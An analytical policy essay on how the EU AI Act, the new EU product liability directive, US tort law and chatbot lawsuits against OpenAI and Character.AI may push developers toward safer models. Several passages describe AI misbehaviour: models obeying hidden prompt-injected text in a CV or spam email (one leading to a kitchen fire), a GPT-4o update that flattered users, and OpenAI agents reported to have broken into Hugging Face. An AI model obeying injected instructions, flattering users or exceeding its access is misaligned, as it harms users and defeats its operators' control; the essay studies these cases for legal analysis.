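The EU AI Act is a good test of both arguments because it lists specific engineering duties and the EU has already postponed them. The duties apply to high-risk systems, meaning AI in uses that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two groups of these systems. Annex I of the Act covers AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement.

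Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system, has lighter duties. A frontier developer whose model runs inside another company's system is usually neither, so the duties affect it mainly through the companies that buy its model. A provider that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €5 million risks at most €150,000.

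### The seven articles

| Article | What must exist | What would satisfy it in practice | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | A documented process, repeated throughout the system's life, for finding and reducing risks | A list of risks with a measure against each, and tests with pass marks set beforehand | System builder |
| 10, data governance | Training, validation and test data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible | Records of where the data came from, and checks for bias and gaps | Whoever trained the model, for training data; system builder, for test data |
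| 11, technical documentation | A file, written before sale and kept current, on how the system works and how the provider tested it | Design description, test reports, an account of any bought-in model | System builder, with information from the developer |
| 12, record-keeping | Automatic logs of events over the system's lifetime | Time-stamped inputs, outputs, model version and human actions | System builder or tool vendor |
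| 13, information for deployers | Instructions that let the deployer interpret the output and use it properly | Accuracy figures, known failures, results for particular groups of people | System builder, from its own tests |
| 14, human oversight | A design that lets people monitor, override and stop the system | A review screen, an override button, guidance for reviewers | System builder or tool vendor; the deployer supplies the reviewers |
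| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Appropriate and consistent performance, and resistance to errors and attacks | Published accuracy figures, stress tests, backups, input filters | Developer, for the model's own behaviour; system builder or tool vendor, for the safeguards around it |

A software firm that has never trained a model can supply most of what the Act requires of high-risk systems. Only Articles 10 and 15 depend much on how the model was trained, and the wording of both leaves room to do less. If a system is developed without training a model, Article 10 covers only the test data, but it is unclear whether this applies to a company that rents an already trained model. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but no particular score.

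Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through better information, and the provider must judge the remaining risk to be acceptable. Providers must also take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a flaw is easier to defend if every available model shares it. If one developer fixed the flaw, providers who stayed with other models would have a harder time justifying their choice. This is probably the best way for these articles to influence how models are trained, though it depends on one developer doing so first.

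The logging duty is more concrete. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires logs that help people spot risky situations, monitor the system after sale and notice changes big enough to call for a new assessment. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. Providers of other systems decide which events to log to meet the article's purposes.

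### A CV-screening tool on a rented model

The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. It also says people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether an applicant was unfairly disadvantaged.

Suppose a small company sells such a tool to employers. The tool sends each CV and the job description to a frontier developer's general-purpose model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. The model returns a score from 0 to 100, and the tool shows recruiters the applicants who score above 70. The company is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and the developer is a supplier.

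The company can do much of the work alone. It can write down the main risks, such as low scores for people with career breaks. It can send the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, count how often one applicant passes and the other fails, and put the results in the technical file and the employer's instructions. For oversight, it can show the recruiter the passages behind each score, let them overrule the score, and stop the tool from rejecting anyone automatically. It can also log the CV, the prompt, the score, the model version and the recruiter's decision.

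Some of the model's weaknesses can also be reduced without changing the model. Suppose its scores for the same CV vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Averaging nine independent runs cuts that to 2 points. The company then pays for nine times as many API calls, so the developer earns more from the legal duty without changing how it trains its models. But if the model also always deducts 5 points for a career break, the average will still be 5 points too low.

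Without the developer, the company cannot

- remove that preference from the rented model, though it can correct for it if it knows the size of the error
- make the model reliably ignore white text on a white page that tells it to award 100 points, though it can strip out hidden text before sending the CV
- check the developer's training data for bias
- examine the model's internal workings to see why an applicant got 64 (the right to an explanation in Article 86 raises this question for rejected applicants)
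- keep a model version running after the developer retires it.

The tool's provider could switch to another developer's model, which would be the clearest way for the Act to reward better training. Or it could use the model less, like a lender that falls back on a simple scoring formula. The tool might use the model only to extract facts that a recruiter could check against the CV, such as years of experience and qualifications, and then compute the score with a published formula. Article 15 doesn't favour a better model over a simpler design.

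Even strict readings of the logging duty seem to require no change to the model. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many failures come from confusion over who does what and whether anyone really exercises oversight. For the CV tool, the extra logging might include whether the recruiter opened the CV before rejecting the applicant, which is a change to the recruiter's screen.

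appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* matches engineering methods to Article 12, and they include tracing a model back to its training data and reconstructing how it was made. Only the developer can do that for a rented model. It may already keep those records for its own use, in which case it would have to share information, not train differently.

### What the developer owes the tool's maker

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component to make a written agreement. The agreement must set out the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. The CV company could therefore ask the developer for dated model versions, notice before a version changes, test results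 for different groups of people, and access for its own tests.

However, Article 25 protects trade secrets and confidential business information, and it does not require anyone to retrain a model that performs badly. In the 2024 text, it is not on the list of duties that can bring the fine of €15 million or 3%, although member states may set other penalties. A company with 30 employees has less leverage in such a negotiation than a large recruitment platform.

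Someone who turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, such as an employer who uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants, can become its provider and take on the duties above. The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. A developer can therefore avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms of use. Refusing high-risk customers means losing the income that is supposed to change the developer's behaviour, but the loss is small if those customers are a small part of its business.

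### How "appropriate" becomes a test

The AI Act's requirements use general words like "appropriate", so the EU relies on harmonised standards to make them specific enough for companies to build to. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft these standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission publishes a reference to each in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity: authorities assume its system meets the corresponding requirement unless they have grounds to think otherwise. According to a draft of the Commission's request, the presumption extends only as far as the standard covers the requirement. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must show in some other way that its system complies.

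The harmonised standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later extension. The first harmonised standard under the Act arrived in October 2026 and covers quality management, meaning a provider's internal procedures for compliance. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that it gives a presumption of conformity only for Article 17, not for Articles 9 to 15.

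CEN's draft covering logging, *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. For Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs enough about how a system was working to check that it matched the version the provider sold and stayed within its intended purpose. An "event" can include an expected change that doesn't happen, such as a review that a recruiter never carried out. If a harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify and attribute it.

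Drafts on risk management and cybersecurity also went out for comment in May. A draft on human oversight followed, which the German standards body DIN opened to the public until 7 October 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The standards on accuracy and robustness, the properties that depend most on training, are further behind. DIN lists both as projects that began on 4 August 2026 and have no drafts yet. The quality-management standard took about a year to go from public comment to the Official Journal. At that pace, a robustness draft would have to go out for comment by about the end of 2026 to be in force when the first high-risk duties apply in December 2027.

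To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC have made a decision they describe as exceptional and temporary (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). A draft that gets a positive response at the comment stage can skip the final vote, and the committee will address the comments in the next edition. This should help providers prepare, but it leaves known objections unresolved in the first edition.

Who writes the standards also matters, because Edelman's account of employment law suggests that regulated organisations will shape what compliance means. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A robustness standard would give the CV company a reason to compare models if it required a measured pass rate under attack, but not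 if it required only a documented testing procedure.

### The 2026 postponement

The missing standards were one reason for the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the high-risk duties for Annex III systems, including CV screening, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) cites delays in setting up national authorities as another reason, and notes that the new dates do not depend on when the standards appear. The duties could therefore apply before the robustness standard exists.

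Companies that held off buying in early 2026 turned out to be right to wait. The fixed dates might make the next deadline more believable, but the original dates were fixed too. The duties could also be reduced as well as delayed. The privacy think tank FPF (2026) notes that the Commission must adopt further rules on which duties it may limit for AI in regulated products, and on what conditions.

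The transitional rule also gives providers a reason not to change their designs. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards (public authorities' systems are treated separately). The CV company could launch in November 2027, pin its tool to one dated model version and avoid the duties for as long as that version remained available. It might then have less reason to adopt a better model, since doing so could count as a significant change and bring in all seven articles at once.

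### What compliance costs per system

The main official estimate of compliance costs dates from April 2021, when the Commission published its proposal for the Act. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo et al., 2021) estimated how long each duty would take and multiplied the time by labour costs. This gave €29,277 a year for a reference system costing €170,000, or about 17% of the investment.

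| Duty | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Training data | €2,763 |

The total assumes that a company does none of this already. The Commission's proposal put the figure much lower, at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking conformity. The largest item, robustness and accuracy, is the most likely to involve the model, but testing and documentation could account for much of that cost. The figures predate the boom in products built on other companies' language models.

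Setting up quality management from scratch is a separate and larger cost. CEPS (2021), the think tank that led the study, put it at €193,000 to €330,000 in a reply to critics. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, had used a figure of up to €400,000 for a small firm with one high-risk product. An EU official told Tech Monitor that this figure came from medical devices and was the maximum for a company with no existing system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff left quality management out of the official estimate, reasoning that most AI companies already had it. That may be truer of a medical-device maker than of a start-up selling a CV tool.

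Later estimates offer little new measurement. SQ Magazine's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Statistics 2026* repeats the €29,277 figure. A more useful estimate comes from Bauer Group's *Effort Assessment & Go/No-Go*, an unfinished guide for the company's own planning. It estimates that a high-risk system the provider assesses itself would take 268 to 536 hours at the start, costing €32,000 to €64,000, and another €12,000 to €25,000 a year. Those sums work out to about €120 an hour, so the estimate covers only staff time and includes nothing for buying a better model or an add-on tool.

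The same guide rules out selling a system in the EU if it needs an outside assessor, or if compliance would take more than 15% of the margin the company expects over three years. One company's planning rule is weak evidence about the market, but it shows that a provider may respond to the Act by leaving the EU market, which creates no demand for controllable or auditable AI.

### What would show that these duties reach training

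Since the duties don't yet apply, spending before December 2027 can only be preparation, but its form could still indicate whether providers want better models. If they did, their agreements under Article 25 would contain measured commitments, such as a limit on how much a named model version's scores for matched CVs can differ. Agreements that covered only documents and notice of changes would suggest that providers had found what they needed elsewhere.

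Customers switching models would be stronger evidence, particularly if CV-screening or credit-scoring companies chose a model for its results on a robustness test and accepted a higher price or lower general ability. Developers might then report those results for each new version and describe training meant to improve them.

To separate the Act's effect from progress that would have happened anyway, researchers could compare how quickly models improve on properties that the standards measure and on similar properties that the standards leave out. If errors on matched CVs fell by 50% between two generations of a model while errors on a comparable task outside the Act fell by 45%, the Act could account for very little of the improvement. If errors on the comparable task fell by only 10%, and the gap opened only after the robustness standard appeared, there would be a much stronger case that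 the Act's duties had affected training.

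## How product liability law treats software that is hard to inspect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985 and covers products that companies first put on the EU market from 9 December 2026. Postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties did not change this date. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to show only that a defect in the product caused damage. Software counts as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and AI providers count as manufacturers.

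Suppose a company sells a home assistant under its own brand. The assistant runs on a frontier developer's model, which the company rents through an API, and it can read its owner's email and switch on appliances. One night an electric hob comes on under a plastic tray. The fire burns the owner's hands and wrecks the kitchen, causing €100,000 in losses. The owner blames the assistant. The company thinks the owner pressed the wrong button in the app, or that the hob failed. The assistant may also have followed hidden instructions in a spam email to turn on everything in the kitchen.

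### What counts as a defect in Europe

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, cybersecurity and any ability the product has to learn after sale. According to the recitals, the introductory notes that help courts interpret the text, a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designed a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. A warning in the manual that the assistant makes mistakes would not make an unsafe assistant safe, which suggests that paperwork alone is not enough. If the spam email caused the fire, the sender's part in it would not reduce what the company owes.

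Manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. They can't do so when the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates under their control, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If an AI assistant was safe in January and a new model version made it unsafe in March, the manufacturer is liable for a fire the assistant causes in April. The manufacturer has no duty to issue updates, but it is also liable if it stays on an old model and a fire results from a weakness that a safety update would have fixed.

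A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, such as a rival's more careful AI model. A manufacturer is also not liable if the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence. Better interpretability would narrow the defence for all developers, because once researchers know how to find a flaw inside a model, a developer that never looked cannot call it undiscoverable.

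The owner could probably sue the frontier developer too, because the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product. But the developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the assistant's design, for example because the company let a model control a hob without asking anyone first. If the company pays, it can try to recover the money from the developer under national law, subject to their contract.

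The directive leaves out many of the losses that worry banks and employers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. Property used only for work is excluded, as is data used even partly for work. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) concludes that software sold purely to businesses is largely outside the regime. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for liability on their own, so a bank customer whose AI agent paid the wrong company would get nothing under the directive. JPMorgan holds customers responsible for losses from an AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

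Product liability is harder to apply to harm caused by words, because the directive excludes information. Under the 1985 law, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective when a reader was hurt by following its incorrect medical advice, as Legal 500's *United Kingdom Product Liability* explains. A chatbot developer could argue that incorrect advice likewise does not make its chatbot defective. An injured user could respond that the defective product is the software that generated the advice.

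### When the evidence is missing

Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can require it to present them in a form that is easy to understand. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

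The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that never logged anything could argue that it has withheld nothing. But courts also presume a defect if the product lacks logging that the law requires. The AI Act will require logging in high-risk systems, but not before December 2027, and a home assistant probably isn't high-risk. Many high-risk systems, such as CV-screening tools, mostly cause losses that the directive excludes. The two laws overlap more in products such as medical devices.

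The rule on technical complexity matters more for the fire. If the owner would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the fire, but shows that the defect or link is likely, the court must presume it. The owner doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company may rebut the presumption, and a log showing that somebody pressed the button in the app would do that. Without a log, the company has to find another way to prove that the assistant didn't cause the fire.

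An injured person generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until the state has put it into national law. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as having done so and found no significant progress in 13 states, including France and Spain. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the difficulty a claimant must show, so claimants there need to show less to trigger the presumption.

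Germany published its new product liability act on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will be able to order disclosure from suppliers and software providers that aren't parties to the case. A frontier developer could therefore have to produce records in a lawsuit against its customer. It could refuse to reveal trade secrets, though, and its refusal would not create a presumption of defect.

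### The American tests

American product liability is state law, and many states require the claimant to show how the maker could have designed the product better. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of the law, a design is defective if "a reasonable alternative design" would have reduced foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

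Suppose an AI assistant acts on a spam email, turns on a hob and starts a fire. The obvious alternative design would require the owner to confirm on a phone before anything hot comes on. An expert can build that in an afternoon and show that it works. Proving that different training would have prevented the fire without making the assistant worse at other things is much harder, since it might take a training run. The easiest proof would be a comparable model that ignored the same email. Where nobody has run such a comparison, a test that requires proof of a safer alternative design mostly encourages companies to add safeguards around the model.

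Some states don't require claimants to show a safer alternative design and instead ask whether the product is as safe as ordinary consumers expect. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Courts may also infer a defect from an accident that wouldn't normally happen without one. But judges disagree about whether software is a product, and product liability generally leaves purely financial losses to contract law.

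Developers might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Section 230 protects a forum, for example, from liability for most of what its users write. But the statute defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information, and a developer is probably at least partly responsible for new text its model writes. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision, have said it doesn't cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during the 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, which the Supreme Court decided without ruling on Section 230.

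Developers can reply that a model builds its answers from other people's text and the user's prompt. This argument is more convincing when the model quotes a web page than when it composes advice. Section 230 should matter less in the kitchen fire, because the owner is complaining about what the assistant did. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over the design of Snapchat's speed filter because their claim didn't depend on anything users published.

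### What a log is worth

No general American rule requires a company to log what its AI system does, but if logs exist, a claimant can demand them in discovery. The company must preserve them once it expects a lawsuit. If it destroys them to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavorable to the company. A company is usually safer if it never records logs, or routinely deletes them after 30 days, than if it deletes them after a complaint arrives.

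Suppose ten owners each bring a €100,000 claim like this one in a year, and the assistant really caused six of the fires. For simplicity, assume that complete logs settle every case correctly. Without logs, all ten European owners persuade a court that the assistant was probably to blame and the company can't rebut that finding, whereas only three American owners can prove their case.

| | Company pays with logs | Company pays without logs |
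|---|---|---|
| EU directive | €600,000 | €1 million |
| Traditional US rules | €600,000 | €300,000 |

The same log saves the company €400,000 in Europe and costs it €300,000 in America. In general, logs save money if the share of claimants who would win without them is larger than the share of accidents the product caused, and the difference is enough to cover storage costs.

A company with a reliable model therefore gains more from keeping logs. If the assistant caused only two of the ten fires, logs would save the company €800,000 in Europe and €100,000 in America. If the assistant caused nine, logs would save only €100,000 in Europe and would cost the company €600,000 in America. I think this is the best reason to expect demand for records to become demand for better models, because the European rules reward companies for having both, while the American rules let a careless company gain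 by keeping no records.

The invented figures exaggerate the contrast. Some European owners would fail to show that the assistant was likely at fault, and some American courts would infer a defect from the fire itself. American companies also keep logs to fix bugs and satisfy business customers.

Most advice to companies concerns records and contracts. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) tells medical and pharmaceutical firms to review how they keep and retrieve evidence, and to ensure that their contracts with software developers give them the information they need to investigate a safety problem. None of this requires interpretability. For example, a log showing that an AI assistant read a spam email and then switched on a hob is enough to decide a case, even if nobody can explain why the model followed the email's instructions.

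### The gaps legislators are arguing over

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, with rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims. It could have helped people whose losses the product directive excludes, such as job applicants who suffered discrimination. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament on 22 October 2026 that national governments had been very reluctant and that no agreement was in sight. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, objects that the Act's fines punish companies without compensating victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation.

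*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the debate split the centrist parties that support the Commission's president. Socialists wanted the directive back, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak called for a liability law that also covers testing and development. Such a law would matter for incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, because a company can't claim under the product directive and a model still under test may not count as a product on the market.

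Italy has acted on its own with Legislative Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September. According to Mondaq, the decree doesn't create strict liability but makes other claims over AI easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose system logs, risk files and records of human oversight. If the company refuses without good reason to hand over documents connected with the AI Act, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. If a company breached the AI Act, the court presumes that the breach caused the damage unless the company proves otherwise. Certification under the Act is not a complete defence.

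The decree covers contract claims as well as others, so it could help a bank customer who lost money to an AI agent. Claimants can also sue the company's liability insurer directly, up to the policy's limit, and the company must reveal its policy within 30 days of a request. But the presumption about causation will do little in claims about high-risk systems until the AI Act's postponed duties apply. If a frontier developer isn't a party to the case and refuses to disclose, it risks a penalty of only €1,500 to €10,000.

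Britain is further behind. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027, proposes treating software and AI systems as products. According to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026), it also asks whether AI models should count as products. Including them could make it easier to sue a developer directly. The commission expects to report in late 2027, and the government doesn't have to follow its advice.

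Where evidence is exceptionally hard to get, the commission would let a defendant either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or try to rebut a presumption of defect. In the example, a company without logs could accept all ten claims and pay about €500,000, less than the €600,000 it would owe with logs. The discount is meant to share the risk fairly, but it could make it cheaper for an unreliable company to keep poor records. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) notes that the commission hasn't proposed a presumption of causation, so some claimants might still get nothing.

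The commission's list of principles for recognising a defect is more promising. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* interprets the list to mean that any one of its seven principles would be enough to establish a defect, though Legal 500's *First Sight Of Landmark Proposals To Reshape Product Liability* (2026) describes them as non-binding guidance. Under one principle, a product would be unsafe if it posed a materially greater risk than other products available at the time with comparable or greater benefits. A company could then be liable for choosing the more easily fooled of two otherwise similar models for its home assistant, provided someone had tested both models in a way a court would trust.

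## Lawsuits over chatbot harm and the changes developers made

American families have sued OpenAI and Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, over deaths and mental illness that the families blame on chatbot conversations. Nine states have also sued OpenAI. In most of these cases the defendant trained the model and could change it, and both companies changed their products during the lawsuits.

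### What the Garcia ruling decided

In October 2024 a mother filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in federal court in Florida, alleging that chatbots on the company's app were responsible for her son's suicide. The defendants, who included Google, argued that a chatbot is a service, which product liability law doesn't cover, and that its messages are protected speech. In May 2025 the judge let the case go ahead. As Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains, she treated the app as a product for claims about faults in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

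Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* lists a lack of age checks and reporting tools among the alleged defects. A developer could add both without changing the model. The ruling is less useful to a plaintiff who claims that training made a model flatter people, because flattery reaches the user only as words. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) interprets the decision more broadly, as covering how the designers meant the system to interact with users, including its defaults. If later courts interpret it narrowly, developers will have more reason to add features than to retrain their models.

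The judge also let claims against a technology supplier proceed, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026). A frontier developer whose model runs inside someone else's app could face similar claims.

All of this concerned only whether the mother's allegations, if true, could support a claim. In January 2026 the parties reported that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided which design choice, if any, was defective. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, treats whether the chatbot was a product as an open question.

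### Where the ChatGPT cases stand

No reported ruling by late November 2026 had found a chatbot defective. Most of the cases against OpenAI were still at an early stage.

| Case | Court | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine* and 11 others | San Francisco Superior Court | Judge coordinated them in February 2026 and paused them until a new judge took over |
| *Lyons* | Federal court, California | Judge refused in April 2026 to halt the case in favour of a related state one |
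| Florida | State court, Highlands County | State sued on 1 June 2026 |
| Eight other states | One state court in each | States sued on 14 October 2026 |
| *Wan* | San Francisco Superior Court | Parents sued on 27 October 2026 |
| Florida State University shooting | Federal court, Florida | OpenAI asked the judge in November 2026 to dismiss amended claims |
| Canadian mass shooting | Federal court, California | OpenAI argued in November 2026 that it has no psychotherapist's duty to warn |

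The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They argue that ChatGPT was a defective product, less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its answer to the court, it relies on a full reading of his chat history and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides therefore argue from the same transcript. Chatbot cases are unusual in this respect because a family can often read the conversations in the user's account.

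In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy put *Raine* and 11 other California cases under joint management, which OpenAI supported and Raine's father opposed. The order also paused legal challenges to the claims, postponing any ruling on whether ChatGPT counts as a product. OpenAI calls it a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), and if a court agrees, strict liability might not apply. Five of the eight cases in the original petition involve deaths and two involve minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

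The families' lawyers allege several design defects: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, flattery of the user's emotions, pressure to keep chatting and round-the-clock availability. OpenAI could turn off the memory or limit the hours without retraining the model. The flattery and the mannerisms come largely from training, so these cases could decide whether the law treats a trained tendency as a design feature. A ruling in the social media cases gives the families some encouragement. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube because there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had hurt the claimant regardless of its content. Design will be harder to separate from content in the chatbot cases, because the chatbot writes the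 content itself.

The states' suits rest mainly on a different theory, deception. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the primary charge as OpenAI allegedly making unfounded claims that its products were safe. A company can end a deception by making the product as safe as it claimed, or by claiming less. Florida wants orders that would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without parental consent, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. OpenAI could obey both without retraining its models. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by disputing material on OpenAI's page about parental controls, so advertising a safety feature can itself create liability. However, Florida also brings product liability claims, which do concern design, according to State AG Report's *Florida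 AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

The eight states that sued in October (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) ask for more than Florida does. *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they want courts to order changes in how ChatGPT works and to restrict OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves. They also cite the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. No other claims in the state suits concern the controllability of agents.

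A court might find system-level remedies easier to order than changes to a model's training. In April 2026 a California judge required OpenAI to keep one user's account locked after his ex-girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Anyone can check whether an account is locked, but enforcing an order to train a less flattering model would require an agreed measure of flattery and someone to run the test.

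### What the companies changed, and when

The table puts the main changes beside the legal event that came shortly before them. It doesn't imply that the event caused the change.

| Date | Change | Level | Legal background |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for under-18s | Model | *Garcia* filed in October; a Texas suit followed in December |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much | Model | None against OpenAI over this |
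| August 2025 | ChatGPT begins to suggest breaks in long sessions | System | *Raine* still three weeks away |
| September 2025 | Parental controls in ChatGPT | System | *Raine* filed on 26 August |
| October 2025 | OpenAI retrains GPT-5 for sensitive conversations and adds safety tests | Model | Same |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | System | *Garcia* heading for trial |
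| January 2026 | ChatGPT starts predicting users' ages | System | Seven more suits filed in November |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Model | Court coordinated 12 cases on 3 February |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Mostly system | Florida's suit filed in June |

Most of these changes add safeguards around the model. Parental controls let a parent link accounts, set quiet hours and receive a warning if ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress. Age prediction estimates whether a person is a minor from how they use ChatGPT, and applies stricter settings if so. ChatGPT for Teens has stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations, though Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the watchdog Common Sense Media found some of them don't work as intended. According to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI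 saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026), OpenAI says the teen version has safeguards against self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and that outside experts review its policies.

Filters and warnings were unlikely to be enough on their own. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long conversations. This is a robustness problem, because the same question can get a safe answer on the first day and an unsafe one after weeks of chat. A break reminder might shorten a conversation, but it doesn't make the model's answers safer if the user continues.

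A later case alleges that the changes failed. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, after OpenAI had added parental controls to ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. His parents allege that ChatGPT knew his age and failed to alert them after he mentioned ending his life 23 days before his death. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that they want children's access restricted until ChatGPT's safety has been independently verified. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says the case will probably join the coordinated proceeding.

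### OpenAI's own before-and-after figures

OpenAI published results for its retrained GPT-5 on 27 October 2025, three weeks after releasing it. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, advising on guidelines or rating responses. Psychiatrists and psychologists then compared over 1,800 responses from the new and older models. An automated grader scored the retrained GPT-5 and the August version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind.

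| Subject of conversation | Fewer bad responses than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | August GPT-5 meets guidelines | October GPT-5 meets guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 50% | 97% |

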